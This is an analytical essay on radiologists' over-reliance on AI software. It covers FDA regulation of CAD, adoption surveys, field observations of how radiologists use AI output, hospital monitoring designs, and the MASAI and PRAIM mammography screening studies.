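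Awareness may also do little to reduce errors, since neither the mild warning at Warwick nor the video for radiologists reduced them significantly. A company could meet an awareness requirement by adding a paragraph to the manual, without changing how often readers miss unmarked cancers.

### The dispute over lighter review

US review of CAD has generally become lighter since the technology's early years. CAD began in class III, the FDA's strictest category. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II* reports that the agency later proposed moving several kinds to class II. The final order is in the Federal Register (2020). According to TechNation, the FDA wanted to reduce the burden on industry, give patients faster access to the software and find the right balance between data from before and after sale.

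Evidence is still needed after the change, since class II marking software must improve readers' performance. A January 2021 proposal went much further and would have ended 510(k) review for many products, including CAD. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports that the government dropped the proposal after objections from radiology societies and others.

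The radiology AI company Harrison.ai revived the idea in October 2025, when it petitioned the FDA to exempt software for marking, diagnosis and triage if its manufacturer already had a related clearance. Under the proposed conditions (Federal Register, 2025), a single clearance for marking, diagnosis or combined software would have qualified a company for exemptions in all three of those categories, while triage software would have needed an earlier triage clearance. In return, companies would have had to monitor their products after sale, train users and publish more information.

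The company mainly argued that US rules are slow and badly suited to a fast-changing technology, and that American patients get access to fewer AI products as a result. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes its claim of an "innovation gap" with other countries. A stronger argument for shifting effort from before to after sale is that good reader studies are difficult and expensive, as Brady and colleagues point out, and they cannot reproduce ordinary work. The disappointing results for CAD came from data collected in practice.

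However, the CAD results appeared nine years after the first approval, when many facilities had already bought the software. Researchers produced the results from existing records, so the results do not show that companies would find and report such problems in their own products.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) also objected, pointing out that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small updates. The American College of Radiology was more open to the exemption but listed conditions for the FDA to impose if it went ahead, including a narrower range of eligible companies and proof that users had suitable clinical qualifications, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*.

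The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency's concerns included false results, variable performance and the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* adds that, for one CAD product category, the agency had put every application over several years on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of these companies already had a clearance for another CAD product, so prior experience had not prevented such problems.

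The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA replied that a radiologist often cannot know whether a mark on a mammogram is right until the woman has had a biopsy. The NHS study supports the FDA's point for missed cancers too, because readers who overlook an unmarked cancer cannot notice that the software missed it.

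As an alternative, the FDA suggested predetermined change control plans, in which the agency agrees in advance to specified updates and how the company will test them. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* (2026) summarises a June 2026 order that sets out class II requirements for measurement software with such a plan, including tests on independent data and a record of each version. These plans make updates faster, but testing the software alone will not show whether radiologists have come to rely on it more.

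A generative AI model that drafts a whole radiology report does not fit neatly into marking, diagnosis or triage. The FDA (2026) asked in an August discussion paper how it should assess the risks of such devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, replied in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, and warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. A tool that only advises a radiologist would seem safer on the independence criterion than one that acts alone, but this depends on the radiologist noticing its mistakes.

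The number of products keeps growing. IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on September 4, 2026, and that radiology accounted for 1,104 of the 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025. The list is incomplete because the FDA finds devices partly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

Few of these products have been shown to help patients, even among those validated on real clinicians. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three had been tested on outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital. The other devices may have been tested in other ways, since a reader study on past images would not count as a prospective trial. The search may also have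 missed trials that did not name the product clearly.

Monitoring after sale could fill part of this gap if hospitals measure over-reliance as well as the software's own errors. Over-reliance is a change in how radiologists make decisions, so to measure it a hospital needs to know what they would have decided without the AI. It could, for example, have them record an opinion on a sample of cases before they see the output. It must then wait for missed cancers to be discovered.

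## Finding out how radiologists use AI in daily work

In the Warwick experiments, the box or message usually appeared with the mammogram, so students could hardly avoid seeing it. A radiologist at work may be free to leave the AI output closed, or may see it only after reaching a decision. Applying a laboratory result to a clinic therefore requires knowing how often and when the radiologists there see the output, and what they do if they disagree with it.

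### How many departments and radiologists use AI

The most complete survey comes from the UK, where the clinical director of every radiology department replied. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% the year before. The most common use was finding features of interest on scans (58% of departments), the kind of help that most experiments with lay participants imitate. Only 11% used AI to draft reports.

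The US figures are less complete. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a 2022 survey in which 44% of 491 hospital leaders, radiologists and other staff said they used imaging AI for clinical purposes. The share was 54% at hospitals with more than 100 beds and 35% at smaller ones. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of the departments surveyed used AI, mainly for strokes. Comparing the two surveys exaggerates the growth in AI use, because hospitals with neuroradiology departments are probably large, and large hospitals were already more likely to use AI in 2022.

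Surveys of individual radiologists can have very low response rates. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (2026) reports on a questionnaire sent to 2,264 members of the Society of Breast Imaging in May 2024. Only 162 (7.2%) replied, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so.

A department can own software that few of its radiologists use. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* summarises a 2024 survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy, Italy, in which 36% used AI daily and 39% did not. The other 25% were unsure whether they did, perhaps because scanners and viewing programs can include AI that isn't obvious to the user. Antonopoulos reports in the Radiological Society of North America's *Daily Bulletin* that 91% of radiologists at a network of 20 imaging centres had used AI tools, but that figure could include radiologists who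 had tried the software only a few times in four years.

These surveys count departments or people. To predict over-reliance, a hospital needs to count cases, especially those in which the radiologist saw the AI output before deciding.

### Three departments in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched radiologists make these decisions at a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Over ten months starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours there, took notes on over 1,000 cases and studied 40 radiologists in three departments. The departments used AI to look for lung cancer, look for breast cancer and estimate children's bone age, which shows whether a child's skeleton is developing at the normal pace.

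In all three departments, radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the AI result. Their judgement differed from the AI result in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, and the AI results never came with an explanation.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main images | CT scan in many thin slices | Mammograms | One X-ray of the hand |
| AI output | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes on areas rated malignant | An age in years and months |
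| Most common disagreement | AI marked extra areas | AI marked extra areas | AI gave a different age |
| Usual response | Investigated the marks and often changed the diagnosis | Looked briefly and dismissed the marks | Checked the X-ray again and kept their own answer |

The chest radiologists investigated each unexpected mark by zooming in on the area, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and comparing earlier scans. One radiologist did this for three marks in places he had not considered suspicious, then rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another could not load the AI results, so she contacted the technician twice and worked on a different case while she waited. When she learned that the system was down, she went through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the software.

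The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending less than three minutes on each case on average. Most of the software's extra marks fell on tissue they had already judged harmless, such as scars or calcium deposits that had not changed for years, and one radiologist said of the output, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." They also trusted their own judgment when the software failed to mark an area that worried them. One explained that a missing mark was no reason to cancel a biopsy.

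In the bone age department, radiologists had expected the software to be useful. In published tests, it had matched specialists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases. At Urbanside, the exact age it estimated roughly agreed with the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. Both figures can be right, because two different ages can fall within the normal range. Radiologists reported whole years and could not see how the software arrived at an answer such as 11 years and 8 months. They could check it only against the same X-ray and a textbook. A heatmap was technically possible for this software, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

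Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the chest radiologists worked the advice into their decisions. The software found nodules that they knew they could miss, they could spend extra time on it, and a CT scan gave them many ways to check a mark. Attitudes to AI do not seem to explain the difference, since all three departments were open to new technology, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. Three departments are too few to tell which of the three reasons mattered most. The study also did not establish who was right when radiologists and software disagreed, so the breast radiologists may have been wise to ignore most of the marks.

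These observations contradict the assumption in laboratory studies that people will consider advice once it is on the screen. They also show how much the response to advice can depend on what else the person reading the image can examine. A student who sees one mammogram and a red box is more like the bone age radiologists than the chest radiologists in this respect, but has far less knowledge to draw on.

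It also matters when radiologists see the AI's result. Urbanside's radiologists examined the image first, as in Kunar's experiments with later prompts, so experiments in which the box appears with the image don't match their work well. But the FDA's concern about readers who know that help is coming still applies. The chest radiologists were relieved when the software found nothing, but Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure whether expecting this reassurance made them search less thoroughly beforehand.

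### When radiologists can choose whether to look

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared emergency X-ray readings in Budapest before and after fracture-detection software was introduced. Radiologists found 89% of fractures in November 2023, when they had no access to the software, and 90% in February 2024, when they could consult it if they wished. Chance could easily explain the difference.

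The February figures show no sign of over-reliance. Of 567 fractures, the radiologists missed 57, all of which the software had detected. The radiologists found all 37 fractures that the software missed. If the lack of a prompt had made them careless, they should have missed some of those 37. Instead, they seem to have lost the benefit of correct output, either because they rejected it or because they never opened it.

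The study cannot separate these two explanations because it counts all the February readings as AI-assisted, whether or not anyone consulted the software. A single specialist decided which fractures were real, so the count leaves out any that the specialist and everyone else missed. Each reading also involved two people, a trainee and a specialist who checked the trainee's interpretation. Even so, the result gives reason not to assume that a department with AI will have the over-reliance seen in experiments where everyone sees the prompt.

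A rough correction for optional use is

effect across all cases = share of cases in which the output is seen in time × effect when it is seen

In the NHS study, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on cancers the software had missed. If radiologists saw the output before deciding in only a quarter of such cases, the fall across all such cases would be 8 points. This assumes that the cases where they open the output are typical and that unopened output has no influence. If radiologists open it mainly when they are unsure, they would be easier to sway, so the fall could be larger than 8 points.

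Sometimes the output comes too late. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* describes fracture software in an emergency department whose results took about eight minutes on average to arrive. Staff also had to close and reopen the image to see them. By then they might already have made a decision or asked a senior colleague. A laboratory study in which the prompt appears instantly does not represent this department, even if the software is equally accurate.

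### What agreement records can show

Hospitals can easily compare AI output with final reports, but the results are hard to interpret. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared them for 650 scans from ordinary practice. The two agreed completely on the presence, number, size and location of nodules in only 16% of scans. In 52%, they disagreed about a nodule that could require action, and the remaining 32% had less important disagreements. A chest radiologist who reviewed the disagreements sided with the original report in all but two scans. However, the reviewer, also a radiologist, may have been prone to the same mistakes as the original readers. Disagreement was also normal at Urbanside.

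In records of AI use on scans for blood clots in the lung, radiologists agreed with the software in 97% of the cases where it found no clot and 84% of those where it found one. This difference could arise even if radiologists placed no trust in the software, so it does not by itself show that they trust negative results too much.

A high rate of agreement between radiologists and AI software does not show that the software influenced the radiologists. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a clot, and the software finds 80 of these and wrongly flags 15 healthy scans. A radiologist who is always right and never looks at the software would agree with 80 of its 95 positive results (84%) and 885 of its 905 negative results (98%).

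In the clot records, which cover several years, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results in the first year but only 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the flagged clots were often real, or they may have started to defer to the software. A change in the software or the patients could also have contributed. In Budapest, for example, the fracture software's own sensitivity was 88% on the November patients and 94% on the February ones. Whatever the cause, the fall in rejections suggests that a half-hour experiment may not show how people will respond to the software after a year.

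In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said they learned a tool's typical errors and rechecked the kinds of findings it often got wrong more carefully, while moving faster through cases it usually handled well. This seems sensible, but a radiologist who was becoming too trusting might give the same description.

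People's reports of their own trust can be misleading in other ways. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 51% of 65 radiologists said they trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only 3% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 6% said they examined a scan less thoroughly after a negative AI result. These answers suggest that over-reliance is rare, yet the experienced NHS readers found far fewer of the cancers that the software had missed. Readers may not notice that the absence of a mark has reassured them.

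### Draft reports

A draft report is harder to ignore than a mark, because the radiologist works directly on the AI's text. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied AI drafts of X-ray reports in a US system of 12 hospitals. Radiologists could select a template containing the draft and then edit it. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 reports begun this way with an equal number that the same radiologists had written before they first used the drafts.

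The average time to document an X-ray fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or by 15.5%, though the saving could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change in speed over the period, so a general improvement in working conditions is unlikely to explain the drop.

The users were not typical, however. The hospitals had given access to a limited group, and the analysis included only radiologists who had used at least ten drafts, which left out anyone who gave up earlier. Radiologists could also choose when to use the template, and may have used it more often for simple X-rays.

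The radiologists edited the software's drafts before signing them. Edits to a typical draft amounted to 31% of its word count for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. But these figures measure changes in wording, and a radiologist can rewrite half a report to suit a personal style and still overlook a fracture that the draft left out.

Huang and colleagues therefore had other radiologists review 800 reports without knowing which ones had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections or other notes to 17 of the 11,980 reports with drafts and to 16 of the reports without drafts. These results are reassuring about average quality, but the study did not test how often people accepted a wrong draft, and most missed findings probably never lead to a correction.

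The lay experiments do not cover this kind of work. A student who sees "Cancer Present" still has to decide and respond, whereas a radiologist with a finished draft can accept a whole set of findings by leaving the text alone. Working from drafts might increase reliance on the AI, or editing them might make radiologists check the findings more carefully. The Warwick results are not a good basis for predicting which will happen.

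### Whether AI saves time

Drafting software does some of a radiologist's writing, but software that marks possible findings gives the radiologist more to check. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down by making them work out which detections are real.

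Observations and surveys support this complaint. At Urbanside, AI added time in all three departments, even on simple cases. Only 11% of the 65 radiologists in the brain haemorrhage survey said that the software had reduced their reading time, and 34% agreed that the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the software's benefits. Specialists in brain imaging were more likely to agree (52%) than the others (24%), perhaps because the specialists needed less help.

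A study of actual reporting times also found no saving. Savage and colleagues followed 9,954 head scans through two phases in 2021, one with AI assistance and one without. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* explains that the software flagged possible haemorrhages in a pop-up window. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage*, accuracy did not differ, and the average time to a report was slightly longer with AI for scans that showed a haemorrhage. In the deployment for lung clots, by contrast, AI shortened the wait by about 12 minutes. An alert can help only if the scan would otherwise have waited in a queue, so the benefit depends on how quickly the hospital already reads its urgent scans.

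Simple arithmetic shows how false marks can use up the time saved elsewhere. Suppose a radiologist spends 10 seconds less on each scan without a mark, and 60 seconds more on each scan with a false one. If m is the share of scans with a false mark and the others have no mark, the software saves time only when

10(1 − m) > 60m

So m must be below one in seven. But radiologists save the 10 seconds by looking at unmarked scans more quickly, which might also make them miss what the software missed. A hospital that buys marking software to save time may therefore be encouraging the over-reliance found in experiments.

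The Royal College of Radiologists concludes that AI is not yet reducing radiologists' workloads overall. Even for report drafting, the use with the best result in its survey, only 24% of the departments using AI said that it reduced workload. Wintermark and colleagues also found that US neuroradiology departments saw little effect on workload.

### Pressures that a laboratory leaves out

Radiologists may not get to keep the time that AI saves. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that some tools will lead employers to expect more work at a faster pace. Staff shortages add to this pressure. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK has 2,300 fewer radiologists than it needs to meet current demand, and Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes US vacancy rates in 2025 as the highest ever.

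Time pressure could lead radiologists to make either of the two main errors seen in the laboratory, accepting or ignoring the AI's output without much thought. The busy breast radiologists at Urbanside dismissed the AI's marks because they had no time to investigate them. A radiologist in a hurry might also accept a negative result and move on. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who expect AI to speed up work may push radiologists towards either error. An experiment in which people work at their own pace cannot show which error will occur in a particular department.

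In the brain haemorrhage survey, 32% of radiologists also felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. One worried that the software "could potentially 'frame' me", and others disliked that an AI result might appear after they had signed their report. As in the aneurysm study, a radiologist may order another scan because of an AI mark even if they don't believe it. Students in lay experiments face no legal risk, so these experiments may underestimate how often false marks lead to further tests.

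Hospital rules on recording disagreement could have a similar effect. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists might examine AI results more carefully if they had to explain why they overruled them. But if only disagreement requires an explanation, agreeing becomes the quicker choice. A hospital could avoid this bias by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the radiologist agreed with the AI.

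Payment affects which AI tools reach radiologists. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports a market-data company's finding that reimbursement determines which imaging AI is widely adopted, and that hospitals are buying AI to add capacity because radiologists are in short supply. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes a 2026 survey of breast radiologists in which 53% named cost as a barrier. Of those without AI, 59% expected it to reduce recalls, but only 35% of those who used it reported a reduction. Wide adoption is therefore weak evidence that a tool helps, as the spread of CAD after Medicare began paying for it also suggests.

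### Collecting the same facts locally

A hospital can find out how its own radiologists use AI by recording four things for a sample of cases:

- **The first impression.** The radiologist saves a decision and a level of confidence before the output appears, and cannot change this entry later.
- **The AI output.** The record includes the software version, the time the output arrived, and whether and when the radiologist opened it.
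- **The final decision.** This includes any further tests that the radiologist recommended.
- **The later outcome.** Depending on the disease, this may be a biopsy, a follow-up scan or a diagnosis months afterwards.

Software can record much of this automatically. The system that Huang and colleagues studied logged every draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken. The radiologist's first impression is harder to get because recording it takes extra work, but without it the hospital cannot tell whether the AI influenced the radiologist or the radiologist already agreed with it. The table shows an invented log of 1,000 yes/no decisions.

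| First impression | AI output | Cases | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 880 | 880 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 54 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |

In this log, the radiologists' final decision matches the AI output in 920 cases, or 92%. They agreed with 26 of its 80 wrong results, but in 20 of those 26 cases they had made the same mistake before seeing the output. After seeing it, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6 cases and from a wrong answer to a right one in 14, so they made 8 more correct decisions with the AI than without it. They also failed to use its correct advice in 26 cases, which was a larger problem here than being misled by its mistakes.

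Recording a first impression can change how people use AI. The veterinary radiologists who had to answer first seldom changed their minds after seeing the AI's output, so a hospital that normally shows the output immediately could underestimate its influence if it asked radiologists to record their first impressions. A fairer test would delay the output on a random selection of cases until the radiologist has made a provisional decision, and show it immediately on the rest. The hospital could then compare the provisional decisions with those made on the other cases, where radiologists saw the output from the start. Radiologists would still see the output on the delayed cases before sending their reports, so no patient would lose the benefit of the software.

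A hospital can get a baseline from radiologists who are not expecting help by first running the software silently, without showing clinicians its results. Huang and colleagues did this with a separate alert for collapsed lungs, which checked 97,651 X-rays. It flagged 78, and the radiologists' reports confirmed a collapsed lung in 56. Records from a silent period also show how often radiologists find what the software misses when they have not seen its output and so cannot be reassured by it.

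The main difficulty is that each reader sees few cancers that the software misses. A screening reader who sees 5,000 women a year, 9 in every 1,000 of whom have cancer, will see about 45 cancers. If the software misses 15% of these, that leaves about seven a year on which to measure the effect of a missing prompt. One hospital would need many readers or many years to get a reliable estimate, so hospitals would do better to combine their records.

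A system for doing so is starting to appear in the US. According to The ICE Community, the American College of Radiology approved a practice standard for imaging AI in 2026 and has described the technical framework of Assess-AI, a registry that helps practices monitor how well their AI performs. To measure over-reliance as well, such a registry would need to collect radiologists' first impressions, the AI output and the final report.

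## Using trials and outcome data to test a prediction from the laboratory

The NHS experiment on automation bias suggests that readers miss more of the cancers that their software misses. If so, some women will be worse off when a screening service adopts AI. But two studies covering more than half a million women in Sweden and Germany found that services detected more cancers with AI than without it. These findings can both be right, because the few women whose cancers the software missed have very little effect on the overall result.

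### The MASAI trial

MASAI took place at four screening sites in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity paid for the trial.

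A computer randomly assigned each woman to have her mammogram read with or without AI. In the AI group, the software gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, about nine in ten mammograms, and two read those that scored 10. The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

| | With AI | Without AI |
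|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers in 44% fewer readings. They recalled slightly more women, but chance could explain that difference.

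The trial's main purpose was to check that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and AI met this standard. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.18. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with no reduction or a small increase.

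The rise in sensitivity should also be interpreted carefully. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Without AI, many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round or never. Finding a cancer a round earlier can help a woman a great deal, but finding one that would never have troubled her (overdiagnosis) does harm. As Sánchez notes, none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

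Laboratory researchers fix the set of cancers in advance, but in MASAI the total number of known cancers rose when readers found more (420 with AI, 355 without). The 7-point gain in the trial and the 32-point loss in the NHS experiment are therefore measured on different scales, and they also cover different cancers.

MASAI is good evidence against a large net harm from this way of using AI. It does not show how readers did on the cancers that the software scored low. The researchers did not run the software on the comparison group's mammograms, so nobody yet knows how many low-scoring cancers two unaided radiologists found there. Even if the AI group turned out to have missed more of these cancers, there would be two possible causes, because a low score both reassured the first reader and meant that there was no second reader.

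### The PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study in which radiologists at 12 German screening sites chose when to use AI. The study analysed 461,818 women whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two used the AI viewer, and the other 201,079 women formed the comparison group. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

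The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal" in the worklist before anyone had read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be harmless, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (plausibly between 6% and 31%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The number of readings did not fall, because two radiologists still read every exam.

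These figures depend heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists read the mammograms tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. The recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, so the adjustment reversed the direction of that result. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for which radiologists read each mammogram and whether the software had tagged it normal. They also repeated the analysis with a pretend intervention that should have had no effect, and found almost none. The correction looks sound, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed it.

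The safety net appeared on 2,233 mammograms, and radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them. Doctors later diagnosed 204 cancers among these women. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that probably overstates the software's benefit. The other radiologist might have caught some of them, and a radiologist who knows that an alert will follow may read less carefully the first time.

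### The cancers that PRAIM's software called normal

PRAIM has one great advantage over MASAI for anyone interested in over-reliance. The software analysed every woman's mammogram, including those in the comparison group, where radiologists read without the AI viewer. The published counts therefore allow a comparison that Eisemann and colleagues do not draw themselves:

| Mammograms tagged "normal" | AI group | Comparison group |
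|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers that radiologists found anyway | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

The rate at which radiologists found these cancers was about 45% lower in the AI group. The fall from 71% to 39% in the NHS experiment is also about 45% in relative terms.

The close match is partly luck. With only 45 cancers, the true reduction could range from nearly zero to about 70%, and the result has borderline statistical significance. The counts are also unadjusted. A radiologist who noticed something odd about a mammogram tagged normal could have opened it in the other viewer, which would have moved cancers from the first column to the second without any over-reliance. The table also omits cancers that nobody found, so the readers' sensitivity can't be calculated from it for either group.

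Still, this is the closest either study comes to directly measuring the predicted harm, and the result is in the predicted direction. If the AI group had found these cancers at the comparison group's rate, it would have found 36 instead of 20. The AI group may therefore have missed 16 cancers, but 204 were found after a safety-net alert. Even if only half of those were found because of the safety net, the service gained far more detections than it may have lost.

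Reading times fit the same explanation. The median was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. But a clearly normal mammogram takes less time to read even without a tag, and the researchers could not record times in the comparison group.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal and every cancer among them had been missed. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, instead of 17.6%. The overall detection rate would therefore have been almost the same whether radiologists completely ignored the "normal" tag or completely trusted it.

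### Where the AI enters the work

The two studies also differ from the NHS experiment in what readers see and when, which changes the errors they can make.

| Study | What the reader sees | How the AI could cause a miss |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | A score on every mammogram from the start; marks on those scoring 8 or more, after a first look | A low score reassures the only reader |
| PRAIM | A "normal" tag from the start; an alert only after clearing a very suspicious mammogram | The tag reassures the reader, or the reader counts on the alert |
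| ScreenTrustCAD | Nothing during the reading; the AI sends high-scoring cases to a group discussion | Hardly at all during the reading; the group may wrongly dismiss a case |
| ScreenTrustMRI | The AI selects women for an MRI scan after a negative mammogram | Only if readers relax because a scan may follow |

The Warwick students relied on the software more when they saw a message on every image. Readers in MASAI's AI group were in a similar position. Because they all saw a score, the trial cannot show whether displaying only high scores would have been better.

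*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which radiologists did not know the AI's result when they read. They could not be reassured by the AI flagging nothing, so the over-reliance seen in the Warwick and NHS experiments had little chance to arise. Two radiologists plus AI did better than the usual arrangement, but adding AI to two human readers saves no reading time.

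ScreenTrustMRI uses the software at an even later stage. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on women with negative mammograms whom AI judged to be at high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This large benefit comes from giving some women a better test, so it is not evidence about how radiologists respond to a prompt.

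In MASAI, radiologists looked at the images before turning on the software's marks. A hospital that cites MASAI to support software that shows marks as soon as the image opens is therefore relying on a trial of a different procedure.

### Routine data and field studies from 2026

The July 2026 paper in *Radiology* on general radiologists, which Pesapane set against the NHS experiment, used routine data and was not a reader study. *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, a comparison of 577,742 mammograms from five US practices before and after the practices adopted new software. The first period ran from September 2021 to May 2022 and the second from August to December 2022. The radiologists had used older CAD before the change, so the comparison is not with unaided reading.

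Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that 60 general radiologists detected 4.99 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with AI software, up from 3.76. This was slightly more than the 4.76 that 35 breast specialists detected with the same software. The general radiologists' recall rate also rose, from 9.06% to 10.40%, or about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, compared with about one in MASAI.

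The new arrangement included a second step, in which the software picked out suspicious mammograms that the general radiologist had cleared and sent them to a breast specialist. The general radiologists' figures may therefore include cancers that a specialist found, so they don't show that AI made general radiologists as good as specialists. The researchers acknowledge that knowing about this second check may also have changed how the radiologists read the mammograms. They had no data on missed or interval cancers, and the lead researcher works for DeepHealth, which makes the software.

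Comparing a service before and after a change is also weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because other things change in the meantime. Denmark's programme reported an even better result, with detection up from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and recalls down by about a fifth (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review covering work up to 2025, advises caution about the larger gains in studies of this type. It points out that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in cancer detection.

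Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes a September 2026 study in which AI found 55 brain aneurysm cases that radiologists had not reported, among 3,856 CT scans from routine care. The headline could mislead a buyer because the radiologists never saw the AI's results. The study shows what the software could add, but not whether radiologists would accept its findings or come to depend on it.

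The aneurysm data give an idea of how many cases radiologists could gain or lose by seeing the software's output. Radiologists found 71.8% of the cases and the software found 84.6%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 195 cases, of which radiologists found 140 and the software 165. On those numbers, radiologists working unaided found 30 cases that the software missed, and the software found 55 that they missed. If seeing the output made radiologists miss 45% of those 30, the same proportional drop as in the NHS experiment, they would lose 13 or 14 cases and could gain up to 55. But if they accepted only one in five of the software's extra findings, which is how often radiologists in the prostate MRI experiment changed their minds when the AI disagreed, they would gain only 11 and find slightly fewer cases overall than they did unaided.

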